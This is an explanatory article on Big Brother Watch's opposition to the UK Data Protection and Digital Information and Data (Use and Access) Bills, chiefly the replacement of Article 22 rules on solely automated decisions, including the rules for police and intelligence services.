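# Big Brother Watch on UK data protection reform and automated decision-making

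## Big Brother Watch, the two data Bills and the law they changed

Big Brother Watch is a British civil liberties and privacy group. Between 2023 and 2025 it opposed large parts of two Bills to change UK data protection law, the rules on how organisations may use information about people. The Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) lapsed because of the 2024 general election. The Labour government then introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill (DUA Bill), which became law in June 2025. The group's main objection to both was that they would give organisations far more freedom to let machines make serious decisions about people. It also objected to new powers for ministers to change the rules, and to changes at the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

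The group calls itself non-partisan and non-profit, and works through Parliament, the media and sometimes the courts. Its main tool for influencing legislation is a briefing for MPs or peers that combines legal argument with amendments ready to table. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Data Protection and Digital Information 2.0 Bill* (2023), written for the Commons committee that May, offers thirteen numbered amendments and an unnumbered one on cookies. Some would delete a few lines, while others propose deleting a whole clause, which MPs do by opposing the question that it "stand part" of the Bill.

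Big Brother Watch also works with allies and writes for the press. According to its *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), eight other organisations, including Liberty and Privacy International, backed the attempt in the Lords to remove that Bill's clause on automated decisions. Its *We Must Protect Our Rights From Automated Decisions* (2018) points readers to a HuffPost UK article of the same title by Griff Ferris, then Big Brother Watch's legal and policy officer. Ferris described an American benefits system that refused a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three, and often blamed claimants for its own mistakes.

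### The law before the Bills

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and after Brexit the UK kept it in domestic law as the UK GDPR. The Data Protection Act 2018 contains the exceptions the UK chose to make, along with separate rules for the police and the intelligence services. In *The Data Protection Bill* (2017), Big Brother Watch complained that splitting the law between two texts would confuse people, who would have to read the GDPR to find most of their rights and then the Act to find the limits on those rights. The two later Bills added another layer of legislation because they amended these texts without replacing either.

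Article 22 of the UK GDPR dealt with decisions made solely by automated means. Suppose someone applies online for a loan and the lender's software turns them down, with no employee involved. Losing the loan is a significant decision, meaning one with a legal effect on the person or a similarly serious one. Under the old Article 22 the applicant had a right not to face such a decision unless one of three exceptions applied:

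- the applicant had given explicit consent;
- the automated decision was necessary for a contract between the applicant and the lender;
- legislation authorised it.

The third exception required the organisation to tell the person in writing that it had taken the decision, according to the wording quoted in a UK Parliament committee report. The person could then ask the organisation to reconsider the decision or make a new one that was not based solely on automation. The original draft allowed 21 days for this, which a government amendment extended to a month.

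The word "solely" raised the question of whether a human had taken the decision if the lender paid someone to click "confirm" on every refusal without reading the file. Big Brother Watch's *New data protection laws* (2018) asked Parliament to make organisations show meaningful human input before they could claim that a system was not fully automated. Eight days later Brendan O'Hara, a Scottish National Party MP, proposed much the same thing in committee but did not press it to a vote, as Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [Lords] (Second sitting) Debate* (2018) records. In the earlier Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017), the minister agreed that human involvement had to be meaningful but said the existing phrase already meant that, so token involvement would not be enough.

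The two sides therefore agreed on what the law meant but not on whether to write that meaning into it. The DPDI Bill later did so, defining a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Big Brother Watch welcomed the change, which it said it had "long called for". Records of its calls for the change go back to at least March 2018.

The group was less careful that month when it told readers that the Data Protection Bill, which became the 2018 Act, removed the right not to face purely automated decisions. Margot James, the minister in the Commons committee, explained more accurately that Article 22 itself allowed exceptions where legislation authorised the decision and safeguarded the person's rights, and that the Bill relied on that exception. The right survived, and by 2023 Big Brother Watch was itself defending Article 22 as a general ban, with exceptions, that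 was still in force.

### From the first Bill to the Act

The House of Commons Library briefing *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (Woodhouse, 2023) gives the early dates. Ministers introduced the DPDI Bill in the Commons on 18 July 2022. They cancelled its second reading, due on 5 September, after Liz Truss won the Conservative leadership. On 8 March 2023 they withdrew the Bill and introduced a No. 2 version, much of it identical. The new Bill had its second reading on 17 April, and a committee examined it over eight sittings between 10 and 23 May, agreeing to none of Labour's amendments. The Bill was carried over into a new session in November, cleared the Commons on 29 November and entered the Lords on 6 December 2023.

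Peers were still considering the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill in the spring of 2024. It had not passed when Parliament dissolved before the July election, as Ashfords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) notes, so it fell.

The replacement, the DUA Bill, started in the Lords instead, where it was introduced on 23 October 2024, according to explanatory notes from UK Parliament (2024). Its Lords report stage, where the whole House considers amendments, opened on 21 January 2025, and MPs held their second reading debate on 12 February. The Commons committee began on 4 March, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Chris Bryant contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025). Further notes from UK Parliament (2025) record that the Bill returned to the Lords with Commons amendments on 7 May.

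The Bill then stalled as the two Houses sent it back and forth. Linkomies (2025), in *Data (Use and Access) Bill 2025 becomes law*, attributes the dispute to AI training and copyright, which was not among Big Brother Watch's objections. The Bill passed both Houses on 11 June and received Royal Assent on 19 June, according to A&O Shearman's *Data (Use and Access) Act gets Royal Assent* (2025). Most of its data protection changes did not apply immediately. Government guidance, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, set out plans to introduce them in stages, between two and twelve months after Royal Assent.

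The clause numbers changed as the Bills went through Parliament, which makes the briefings and debates hard to match up. The DPDI clause numbers below are from the May 2023 Commons text unless marked otherwise.

| Provision | DPDI Bill | DUA Bill | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated decisions | Clause 11; clause 14 in the Lords | Clause 80 | Section 80 of the Act |
| Recognised legitimate interests (listed purposes that need no balancing against a person's rights) | Clause 5 | Clause 70 | Enacted |
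| Reuse of data for a new purpose | Clause 6 | Clause 71 | Enacted |
| Regulator's duty to consider innovation and competition | Clause 27 | Clause 91 | Enacted |
| Ministers' strategic priorities for the regulator | Clause 28 | None | Dropped |
| Narrower definition of personal data | Clause 1 | None | Dropped |
| Refusal of "vexatious" requests | Clause 7 | None | Dropped |
| Access to benefit claimants' bank data | Clause 128 and Schedule 11 in the Lords | None | Dropped from this Bill |

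The first row matters most for what follows. In a speech collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that clause 80 was very similar to the old clause 14, except for one sub-paragraph. This similarity let Big Brother Watch reuse much of its 2023 argument in 2025.

### The government's case for reform

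Both governments argued that their Bills would help the economy grow. Michelle Donelan, the Conservative Secretary of State who introduced the No. 2 Bill, said it would add £4.7 billion to the economy over a decade. Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers* reported that Labour forecast £10 billion over ten years for the DUA Bill. These totals are little help in judging the disputed clauses, because they cover wide-ranging Bills that also set up digital identity services and schemes for moving customer data between competing suppliers. A supporter of the growth case could have accepted those parts and still voted against the clause on automated decisions.

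Ministers' other two arguments were cost and clarity. They said the DPDI Bill would cut the paperwork organisations need to show they comply, and would make organisations more confident about when they could use personal data without consent. Woodhouse records that Julia Lopez, then the data minister, described a move away from an "inflexible one-size-fits-all regime" towards one based on risk. Donelan said the government had designed the Bill with industry, business, privacy and consumer groups. Big Brother Watch disputed Donelan's claim and said there had been little or no engagement with civil society.

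On cost, Big Brother Watch replied that any firm trading with the EU must still meet the EU's own GDPR. Such a firm would have to follow both standards or ignore the looser British one, and the group expected many to ignore it. It also thought guidance would clear up confusion better than legislation. The point about exporters is reasonable, but it seems to conflict with the group's 2025 warning that automated decisions would probably become the norm, since firms that ignore the looser rules will not automate more because of them. The two claims are compatible only if domestic firms and public bodies do most of the extra automating, which is plausible, though the group did not argue this.

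A bigger worry than cost was losing "adequacy", the European Commission's finding that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely from the EU. Lucy Powell, speaking for Labour in April 2023, called data reform "welcome and long overdue" but listed the possible loss of adequacy among her concerns. Lopez answered that ministers had kept the Commission informed and that she expected the UK to keep its status. Clifford Chance's *UK data reform resurrected* (2024) found much of the DUA Bill substantially similar to the first Bill, and inferred that Labour had dropped most of the missing proposals in order to protect adequacy.

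### Personal data, access requests, bank accounts and identity checks

The narrower definition of personal data was one of the proposals that were dropped. The 2018 Act covers any information relating to a living person who is identified or identifiable, directly or indirectly. Clause 1 of the DPDI Bill would have treated information as personal only if the organisation holding it could identify the person by reasonable means at the time, or ought to have known that someone else would obtain the data and could do so. Big Brother Watch wanted the clause deleted because the same record could be protected when one organisation held it but not when another did. Its best example came from the data protection specialist Chris Pounder. A facial recognition camera scans a passer-by who is not on the watchlist and deletes the image at once. Because the operator never identifies that person, the scan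 might fall outside data protection law. The group went too far in calling the test "wholly subjective", since a court can apply "reasonable means" and "ought to know" objectively, but the scan in Pounder's example could lose protection even under an objective test.

The DUA Bill also left out the change to subject access requests, by which people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. An organisation may refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded" or excessive. Clause 7 of the earlier Bill would have replaced "manifestly unfounded" with "vexatious" and let the organisation take its own resources into account. Ministers said the change was aimed at requests made with no intention of getting personal information. Big Brother Watch answered that organisations could already refuse those, and that under the clause a body could underfund its records team and then cite a lack of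 resources. The group had itself used subject access requests to show that government units were recording criticism of official policy by MPs, journalists and academics. Public Law Project (2023), a legal charity, warned that the lower threshold for refusal risked systemic breaches of the right to private life.

Liam Byrne, a former immigration minister, also saw value in these requests. He told the 2018 committee that he had lost cases because of what they disclosed, and that releasing the material had sometimes been right. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists the exemption for vexatious requests among the parts Labour removed. The 2025 Act requires organisations to make only "reasonable and proportionate" searches, but Clifford Chance treats that as putting existing guidance into law.

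The bank account power was a late addition to the Bill, one of 240 government amendments counted in Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*. It would have let the Department for Work and Pensions obtain bank information about anyone receiving state benefits, and about linked accounts, without suspecting fraud or error. Big Brother Watch organised an open letter against it. JUSTICE, which signed the letter, argues in its own *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* that the intrusion was excessive, that the power could discriminate against disabled people, and that ministers added it at Commons report stage, so the committee never heard evidence on it. The power fell with the Bill, and the DUA Bill did not revive it. This was only a partial win, because Labour put a version of the power into the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill in January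 2025.

The last of these disputes was over digital identity. Both Bills set up a framework for digital identity services, but neither included the right Big Brother Watch wanted, to prove one's identity without them. Its 2023 amendment would have made any organisation using such a service offer a non-digital alternative and tell people about it before the check. Lord Kamall, a Conservative peer, tabled a version in 2024 with cross-party signatures. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then in opposition, complained that the earlier Bill gave no assurance that people could opt out. Within months she was taking the DUA Bill, which also lacked that assurance, through the Lords for Labour.

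By February 2025 Big Brother Watch had softened its request, asking for offline alternatives "where reasonably practicable", with support from Age UK and the Digital Poverty Alliance. It cited figures showing that 7% of UK households, and 18% of those on low incomes, have no internet access. The group accepted that the government had no immediate plan for a mandatory digital ID across the UK, but worried that banks, employers and public offices might each stop offering an offline option until people had no real choice. The Act contains no general right that would prevent this.

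## Replacing the right not to face solely automated decisions

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Article 22A defines the decisions covered, Article 22B limits the use of special category data in them, and Article 22C lists the safeguards an organisation must provide for the person affected. Article 22D lets ministers adjust the rules. Big Brother Watch asked Parliament to reject the whole change in both Bills, although it welcomed the new definition of a solely automated decision.

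### What the new articles require

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The article leaves the meaning of a significant decision essentially unchanged. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to assess or predict things about a person.

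The Act does not say what skills or authority the human reviewer needs. Lord Clement-Jones proposed requiring the reviewer to have the competence, training and authority to alter the decision. Baroness Jones had tabled the same amendment to the earlier Bill. As the minister on 16 December 2024, she replied that the definition already went beyond a tick-box exercise and that the regulator's guidance ruled out token gestures (Hansard, *Grand Committee*, 2024).

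Article 22B keeps a ban on solely automated significant decisions based even partly on special category data, with two exceptions. An organisation may take such a decision if the person has given explicit consent covering all the personal data used. It may also do so if the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, but the use of the data must then also serve a substantial public interest. The article separately bars any solely automated significant decision that relies on a recognised legitimate interest, whatever kind of data it uses. Big Brother Watch took this as a tacit admission that such uses carry more risk.

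Article 22C applies to every solely automated significant decision, including those that Article 22B allows. The organisation must have safeguards that:

- provide the person with information about the decision;
- enable them to make representations about it;
- enable them to obtain human intervention;
- enable them to contest it.

### A job applicant under the old rule and the new one

Suppose a company's software rejects a job applicant because of their postcode and a gap in their work history, and no employee reads the application. The rejection is a significant decision because losing the chance of a job is a serious enough effect.

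Under the old Article 22, the company needed an exception to reject an applicant by software alone. Unless some law authorised the rejection, the company had to rely on explicit consent or contractual necessity, and both were doubtful. Consent means little if refusing it rules the applicant out of the job. Automation was arguably unnecessary because staff could have read the applications, though an employer with thousands of them might call that impractical. Without a valid exception, the rejection was unlawful however accurate the software was. If the company relied on consent or necessity, the applicant could still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

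Under the new articles, the company needs no exception because neither postcode nor work history is special category data. It still needs a lawful basis, as for any use of personal data, and must provide the four safeguards. The applicant can ask for a person to review the decision but can no longer object simply because it was automated. If the software also used an answer about the applicant's health, Article 22B would apply and the company would have to meet one of its two conditions.

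Lord Lucas, a Conservative peer, asked for this kind of worked example in December 2024. He said his daughter's friends were getting hundreds of unexplained rejections, and that he had studied the clause without finding the safeguards Baroness Jones described. She agreed to write to him. Article 22C requires "information" about a decision but does not mention reasons, so the Act leaves part of his question open. Baroness Jones said other parts of the UK GDPR require meaningful information about the logic involved, but this applicant might not learn from a general account of how the software works that the postcode was the problem.

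### From a ban with exceptions to a permission with exceptions

Big Brother Watch's main argument was that the new articles reverse the old rule. The example supports this for ordinary data. Big Brother Watch also quoted the human rights memorandum on the DUA Bill, in which the government gave the objective as "authorising [automated decision-making] for all purposes" and expected the number of such decisions to rise.

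Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister taking the earlier Bill through the Lords, denied that anyone would lose protection. Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024) records him telling peers on 27 March 2024 that the reforms would clarify and simplify the rules "without watering down any of the protections for data subjects". He said people kept a right to object to solely automated decisions, and that this right had never been absolute. He had already said on 25 March that the protections would not be watered down. Before he repeated this, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, objected that safeguards are not the same as a right.

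The applicant whose employer had no valid exception has lost a protection that nothing in Article 22C replaces, although Viscount Camrose was correct that the old law had exceptions, and the new safeguards resemble the old ones. The regulator, the ICO, now describes the change much as Big Brother Watch did. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes it as saying that the Act moves the law "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

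Viscount Camrose added to the government's general case about growth and clarity by arguing that less prescriptive law makes organisations take more responsibility for results. When Baroness Harding, a Conservative, asked how that could strengthen safeguards, he gave an example about data protection officers, not automated decisions. Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that the first Bill's impact assessment put savings on compliance costs for AI and machine learning at only about £7.3 million, out of £295 million in total.

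The industry body techUK supported the DUA Bill, and Lord Knight, a Labour peer, summarised its briefing for the Lords. techUK favoured automated decisions for uses such as faster logins and personalisation, but it wanted a risk-based approach and thought employment decisions needed special attention. Logins and personalisation rarely have a legal or similarly significant effect, so the old Article 22 seldom restricted them. The new articles matter most for jobs, loans and benefits, and Article 22C gives job applicants the same four safeguards as anyone else.

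### Who has to prove what

Big Brother Watch also argued that the change moves the burden of proof onto the person harmed. It said in 2023 that under the old law, using a machine to make a significant decision was itself a violation unless an exception applied, so people did not have to prove discrimination. It added that companies often protect their software as a trade secret, and that even someone with access may struggle to work out how the software reached a result.

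This is only partly right. A rejected applicant can ask for human intervention under Article 22C without proving anything. The old system also depended on people complaining, because an employer with no valid exception could carry on until someone noticed. But if an applicant wanted the decision declared unlawful, the employer previously had to show that an exception applied. Now, if the safeguards are in place, the applicant has to find something else wrong, such as discrimination or inaccurate data.

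The burden is greater because human intervention can come after the employer has filled the post, and Article 22C sets no deadline for it. Lord Clement-Jones complained in March 2024 that the clause gave no timescale for providing information or hearing a challenge, and no indication of how thorough the human review must be. Article 22C still lacks these details, although ministers can add them by regulations.

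### Ordinary data that stands in for race or sex

In the DUA Bill's impact assessment, which Big Brother Watch quotes, the government accepted that automated decisions can discriminate, and that historical biases in data made this more likely for people with protected characteristics "such as race, gender, and age". The government answered that the Bill kept the limits on special category data.

Big Brother Watch replied that ordinary data can act as a proxy for protected characteristics. A name or occupation can indicate a person's sex, and a postcode can indicate their race. In the example above, software that marks down certain postcodes could reject more applicants from one ethnic group without processing anyone's ethnicity. Citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, the group added that the remaining ban might not cover decisions that use inferred emotions or regional accents.

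I think this is the group's strongest argument, and it could have gone further. Sex and age are not special category data, so Article 22B does not stop software from using them directly.

Elsewhere in the briefing, the group wrongly gave sex as an example of special category data, which may be why it missed the point.

Two things limit the argument. The old Article 22 did not deal with proxies either, since a lender with a valid exception could use postcodes. The Equality Act 2010 also still prohibits discrimination by private firms and public bodies. Baroness Jones relied on that Act when she turned down an amendment banning automated decisions that breach it. Her answer was legally sound, but a rejected applicant sees only their own result, and it usually takes many results to reveal that a postcode is working as a proxy for race. More automated decisions under the new rules would mean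 more chances for this to happen unnoticed.

### The cases Big Brother Watch relied on

The group supported these arguments with British cases, but most of them do not clearly involve solely automated decisions.

A statistical model set A-level grades in 2020 after the government cancelled exams. The government's equality assessment of the earlier Bill, which Big Brother Watch quotes, said there had been precautions against bias, but that differences between schools' pupils "inevitably" produced different outcomes by race and sex. This is good evidence about proxies. The grading was also arguably a solely automated decision, because teachers supplied the model with rankings of their pupils but did not decide the grades.

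Big Brother Watch, 18 other organisations and 34 individuals also cited the A-levels in a joint letter to Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State, on 6 December 2024, published by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group (2024). They wrote that pupils could challenge such grades under the existing law but not under the Bill. The text of Article 22C shows that this is wrong. If the grading was solely automated and significant, pupils could contest it and obtain human intervention. If it was not solely automated, the old Article 22 would not have helped them either. The claim would be true only if ministers used their powers to declare that such grades were not significant decisions, a risk Lord Clement-Jones had raised in March.

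The benefits algorithm is weaker evidence. Big Brother Watch cites a June 2024 Guardian report that a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for investigation over housing benefit fraud and error. The briefing does not include the total number of people flagged, so it gives no error rate. A flag prompts an official to investigate but does not itself refuse benefit, so it would fall under Article 22 or its replacement only if it had a similarly significant effect, or if officials cut off payments without really considering the case.

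Big Brother Watch's briefings cite *Poverty Panopticon*, its 2021 report on algorithms in the welfare system, as evidence that such systems reinforce economic disparities and that public bodies use broad exemptions to keep them secret. The briefings give no figures from the report and no example of software refusing a benefit without an official's involvement.

Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, gave the Lords another example from the DWP, a model that checks applications for universal credit advances. The department's own analysis found disparities in wrong referrals for every protected characteristic it examined, including age and disability. The department said these disparities raised no immediate concerns of discrimination. Here too, the model refers cases but does not necessarily decide them.

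The joint letter also cited a clearer case of solely automated decisions, from the Netherlands, where Uber dismissed drivers after software flagged them for fraud. According to Viscount Colville, the Dutch court found that human involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act" and applied Article 22. Drivers in Britain could make the same argument under Article 22A. If they won, they would now get the Article 22C safeguards, whereas the old law would also have required Uber to show that an exception applied.

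The DWP cases better support a different amendment, Lord Clement-Jones's proposal to extend the safeguards to "predominantly" automated decisions. This could have covered decisions by officials who relied heavily on a software flag. Baroness Kidron supported it as a way to stop organisations adding trivial human steps. Baroness Jones rejected it, saying such decisions already include meaningful human involvement. Viscount Camrose, by then in opposition, preferred a clear line between solely automated decisions and the rest.

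### Whether people will know

Big Brother Watch changed its complaint about notification between the two Bills. In 2023 it objected that a duty to "notify" people had become a duty to "provide" information. It feared that organisations would wait to be asked, or would only mention automated decisions in a privacy policy. The fear had some basis, since the explanatory notes said the safeguards "may include" notifying people "where appropriate".

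By February 2025 Big Brother Watch had moved the contrast with "notify" to its section on policing. On the general rules, it said the safeguards added nothing to the old ones and people might not be notified even when a decision used their most sensitive data. This was a more careful complaint, because the old duty to notify in writing covered only decisions authorised by law, so the rejected job applicant would probably never have had that right. But Big Brother Watch still called the safeguards "watered-down" a few pages earlier in the briefing, which does not fit well with saying they were merely no better than the old ones.

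Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked in December 2024 whether notification meant a personalised response. Baroness Jones told peers she understood that it did, and that everyone affected would get their own notification "rather than it just being on a website". Big Brother Watch repeated its worry two months later without addressing this assurance.

The wording of Article 22C gives her some support. Organisations must "provide" information but only "enable" the other three safeguards, which suggests the information should not depend on a request. It must also concern decisions taken about the individual, so a general privacy policy looks inadequate. But the article does not specify when organisations must provide the information, and a minister's understanding protects people less than an express duty to notify them would.

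### The attempts to delete the clause

Peers debated deleting the provision in both Bills. On 27 March 2024 Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding spoke for removing clause 14, after Lord Clement-Jones and the Conservative Lord Kamall had signed a notice opposing it. Baroness Harding favoured automated decisions in general but thought society should debate the change properly first. Baroness Jones, then leading for Labour, concentrated on narrower amendments, including one on workers' rights.

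On 16 December Lord Clement-Jones tried again to have clause 80 deleted and named Big Brother Watch among the organisations supporting him. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher, thanked him for opposing the clause and called the weakening of Article 22 a retrograde step. Baroness Kidron sympathised with all the amendments. In both debates Lord Clement-Jones withdrew his lead amendment and the committee agreed the clause. Both were held in Grand Committee, where peers do not hold formal votes, so the outcome is weak evidence of how much support deletion had.

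Big Brother Watch then asked MPs in February 2025 to oppose clause 80, but Parliament kept it. Articles 22A to 22C as enacted do not include the peers' proposed wording on competent reviewers and personalised explanations.

### The rules since February 2026

According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. An applicant rejected by software in January 2026 can therefore still rely on the old Article 22.

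The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. It covers how organisations can tell whether a decision falls under Article 22A, and the previous guidance remains available until the new version is final. The consultation closed on 29 May. On the day it opened, the ICO also published a report on recruitment. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* notes that employers must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks, where automated decisions are likely to create a high risk for applicants. The company in the example would probably need one, and could use it to check whether postcodes were acting as a proxy for race.

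The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also being prepared, and the regulator was collecting evidence for it on AI agents, including their security and who is legally responsible for the data they use (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). Baroness Jones had told peers that updated guidance would explain meaningful human involvement, but in mid-November the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as "forthcoming". Organisations have therefore been applying the new test since February with only a draft to explain it.

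## Automated decisions by police and intelligence services

Decisions by a police force about whom to prosecute, or by MI5 about whom to investigate, fall under different rules from decisions about loans and job applications. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs law enforcement by the police and other bodies, such as prisons, and Part 4 governs the intelligence services. Section 80 of the DUA Act changed both parts. In 2025 Big Brother Watch warned that the police changes would bring "discriminatory, techno-authoritarianism" to Britain. It did not offer MPs a separate amendment on policing, because deleting the whole clause would have removed these changes too.

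### What the police had to do before

Section 49 of the 2018 Act, headed *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, barred the police from taking a significant decision solely by automated means unless the law required or authorised it. The police could not rely on consent or contract, the other exceptions in Article 22. A decision was significant if it had an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affected them.

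Where the law did authorise such a decision, section 50 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* required the police to provide the same safeguards as other organisations. They had to notify the person affected promptly in writing, and that person had a month to ask for reconsideration or a new decision. The force then had a further month to comply and report the outcome in writing. Section 50 contained no exception for live investigations.

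A police force might let software alone decide whether to prosecute a suspect or offer them a rehabilitation course, based on a score for their risk of reoffending. Under the old rules, the force needed legal authority to decide this way, and the suspect should have received written notice.

### What the police can automate now

Section 50A of the 2018 Act, inserted by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, uses the same test of "no meaningful human involvement" as Article 22A, but covers only decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. The explanatory notes to the 2025 Act justify the word "adverse" on the ground that people are unlikely to see most police decisions about them as positive. The adverse-effect requirement narrows the old definition a little, but few people would want to contest a decision in their favour.

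Section 50B restricts solely automated decisions only where they use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health, religion or biometrics. The police may still take those decisions with the person's explicit consent, or if the law requires or authorises them. Criminal records are not on the list of sensitive data, so a police force could score suspects on past arrests and postcode without meeting either condition.

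Big Brother Watch concluded that the police could automate decisions "without limitation". It expected them to read "authorised by law" very broadly, citing live facial recognition as an example. According to the briefing, more than seven forces, including South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police, based their use of it on common law and a patchwork of older statutes, because no specific law covered it. A legal challenge to its use was under way when the group wrote.

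Police use of facial recognition is a reasonable guide to how they might interpret the phrase, but it does not show that the new rule is looser, because the old section 49 had the same exception and applied it to every kind of data. If general policing powers are enough to authorise an automated decision, they were also enough before 2026, and the old ban was weaker than Big Brother Watch implied. If they are not enough, section 50B still prohibits using sensitive data for such decisions without consent.

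The larger change is to ordinary data, where the police no longer need specific authority to automate a decision. The phrase "without limitation" is wrong even there, because the force must either provide the safeguards in section 50C or have a human reconsider the decision, and equality law still applies.

The group also misread how the police rules fit with the rest of the Act. It noted that section 50B, unlike Article 22B, does not rule out decisions that rely on a recognised legitimate interest, and inferred that a minister could allow automated policing with sensitive data by adding to the list of such interests. But recognised legitimate interests are part of the UK GDPR, and according to the explanatory notes, public authorities cannot rely on them when performing their tasks. The group was right that section 50B has no "substantial public interest" test. Police use of sensitive data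 without consent must instead meet one of the conditions in Schedule 8 to the 2018 Act, which the briefing does not mention.

### Tipping off suspects

Section 50C gives people the same four safeguards as Article 22C, but the old duty to notify people in writing and both one-month deadlines are gone. Big Brother Watch's complaint about notification is stronger here than it was for private firms, because the law used to expressly require the police to notify people.

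A force can also withhold all four safeguards if it needs to for one of these reasons:

- to avoid obstructing an official or legal inquiry, investigation or procedure;
- to avoid prejudicing the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of crime, or the execution of criminal penalties;
- to protect public security;
- to safeguard national security;
- to protect the rights and freedoms of others.

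In return, it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

The government explained this in its human rights memorandum on the DUA Bill, which Big Brother Watch quotes. It said that police rarely used automated decisions and that having to inform people every time "could tip off people that they are subject to investigation". The memorandum on the earlier Bill, quoted in Big Brother Watch's 2023 briefing, also said that the duty limited the "operational usefulness" of the technology. The concern had some merit, because promptly notifying someone whom software had picked out for covert surveillance would defeat the purpose of the surveillance.

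Big Brother Watch answered that the Bill provided no course of action after a secret decision, even if the human reviewer found the software had been wrong. As enacted, section 50C requires a force to reconsider the decision but does not expressly require it to reverse a mistake, repair the damage or tell the person. A force that stood by a decision its own officer had found to be wrong would struggle to defend it in court, but the person affected would first have to find out. Under the old section 50, the force had to report the outcome to anyone who asked it to reconsider.

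The tipping-off argument also justifies less secrecy than section 50C allows. It supports waiting until the investigation is over to tell a suspect, and Parliament could have required the police to tell them then. Arguably the section already requires this, because the exemption applies only while it is needed for a listed reason. But the wording is not explicit, and a force might not reconsider telling the suspect once a human has reviewed the decision.

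The exemption is harder to justify for the prosecution decision in the example. The suspect already knows about the charge, so the force would have to explain how revealing the software's role could prejudice the case. Big Brother Watch doubted that the police would apply the exemption so carefully, citing its research on secrecy in the welfare system.

That leaves much of the checking to the regulator, the ICO. In *DUA Bill*, written for Open Rights Group, delli Santi (2024) argued that the ICO relied too heavily on reprimands, which have no legal force. The ICO had issued reprimands after Sussex and Surrey police recorded the conversations of hundreds of thousands of people without consent.

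The ICO's guidance for police, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), calls the human review a "new safeguard". This is fair in one respect, since a force must now carry out the review without waiting for a request. But the review applies only when the force has withheld the other safeguards.

### Tools that advised and tools that decided

To support its case, Big Brother Watch cited four technologies it said it had "successfully scrutinised and challenged". The list is almost identical in the 2023 and 2025 briefings.

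| Tool | What it did, according to Big Brother Watch | The group's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HART | Predicted reoffending to inform charging decisions | Used postcodes as part of the prediction |
| PredPol | Helped allocate police resources | Relied on postcodes |
| Gangs Matrix | Collected "intelligence" | Disproportionately affected innocent young black men |
| Facial recognition | Identified people from images of their faces | Demographic bias, disproportionately affecting people of colour |

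None of these descriptions shows software making a significant decision by itself. HART comes closest, but officers made the charging decisions it informed. PredPol guided police to places, so it may not have made decisions about particular people. The Gangs Matrix stored information, and its effects depended on how officers and others used it. A facial recognition match can lead to a stop, but if an officer properly considers whether to make that stop, the decision is not solely automated.

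Sections 50A to 50C do not regulate advice. If officers weighed HART's score against other evidence, neither the old rules nor the new ones would have applied, however biased the score. A court could find that officers had no meaningful involvement if they simply followed the score. Section 50A helps that argument because, like Article 22A, it makes profiling a factor in the test for meaningful involvement.

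The four tools are therefore better evidence of what could go wrong than of what the Act changed. They suggest that the police will use proxies such as postcodes, and that this kind of tool can harm people who have done nothing wrong. If a force now let a tool like HART decide alone, it would no longer need legal authority to do so, provided the decision used no sensitive data. A suspect who challenged the decision would face the same burden of proof as the rejected job applicant.

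### The intelligence services' looser test

Part 4 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* bars the intelligence services from taking an automated decision that significantly affects someone, unless the law requires or authorises it, the person consents, or the decision concerns a contract with that person. As amended, section 96 covers only "entirely automated" decisions. A decision is not covered if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision".

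A decision by the intelligence services falls outside the rules on automated decisions if a person had an opportunity to take part in it, even if nobody did. The police rules, by contrast, still apply when an officer merely clicks "confirm". Big Brother Watch compared the intelligence services' arrangement to a cookie banner that nobody needs to answer. The explanatory notes set out the services' definition but give no reason why it needs to differ from the police one.

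The group's example was a vetting system that processes large amounts of sensitive data and flags people as suspicious, so that they lose work. If no officer can override the flag, the decision is entirely automated and the service needs one of the exceptions. If an officer can override it but never opens the file, section 96 does not apply, and neither does section 97, which gives people a right to intervene in some automated decisions. Big Brother Watch was right that this leaves a wide gap.

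The old law did not fully protect everyone in this position, though. If the person had applied to work for the service itself, the contract exception could already have allowed entirely automated vetting. The original section 97 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* also excluded decisions about whether to enter into a contract with the person.

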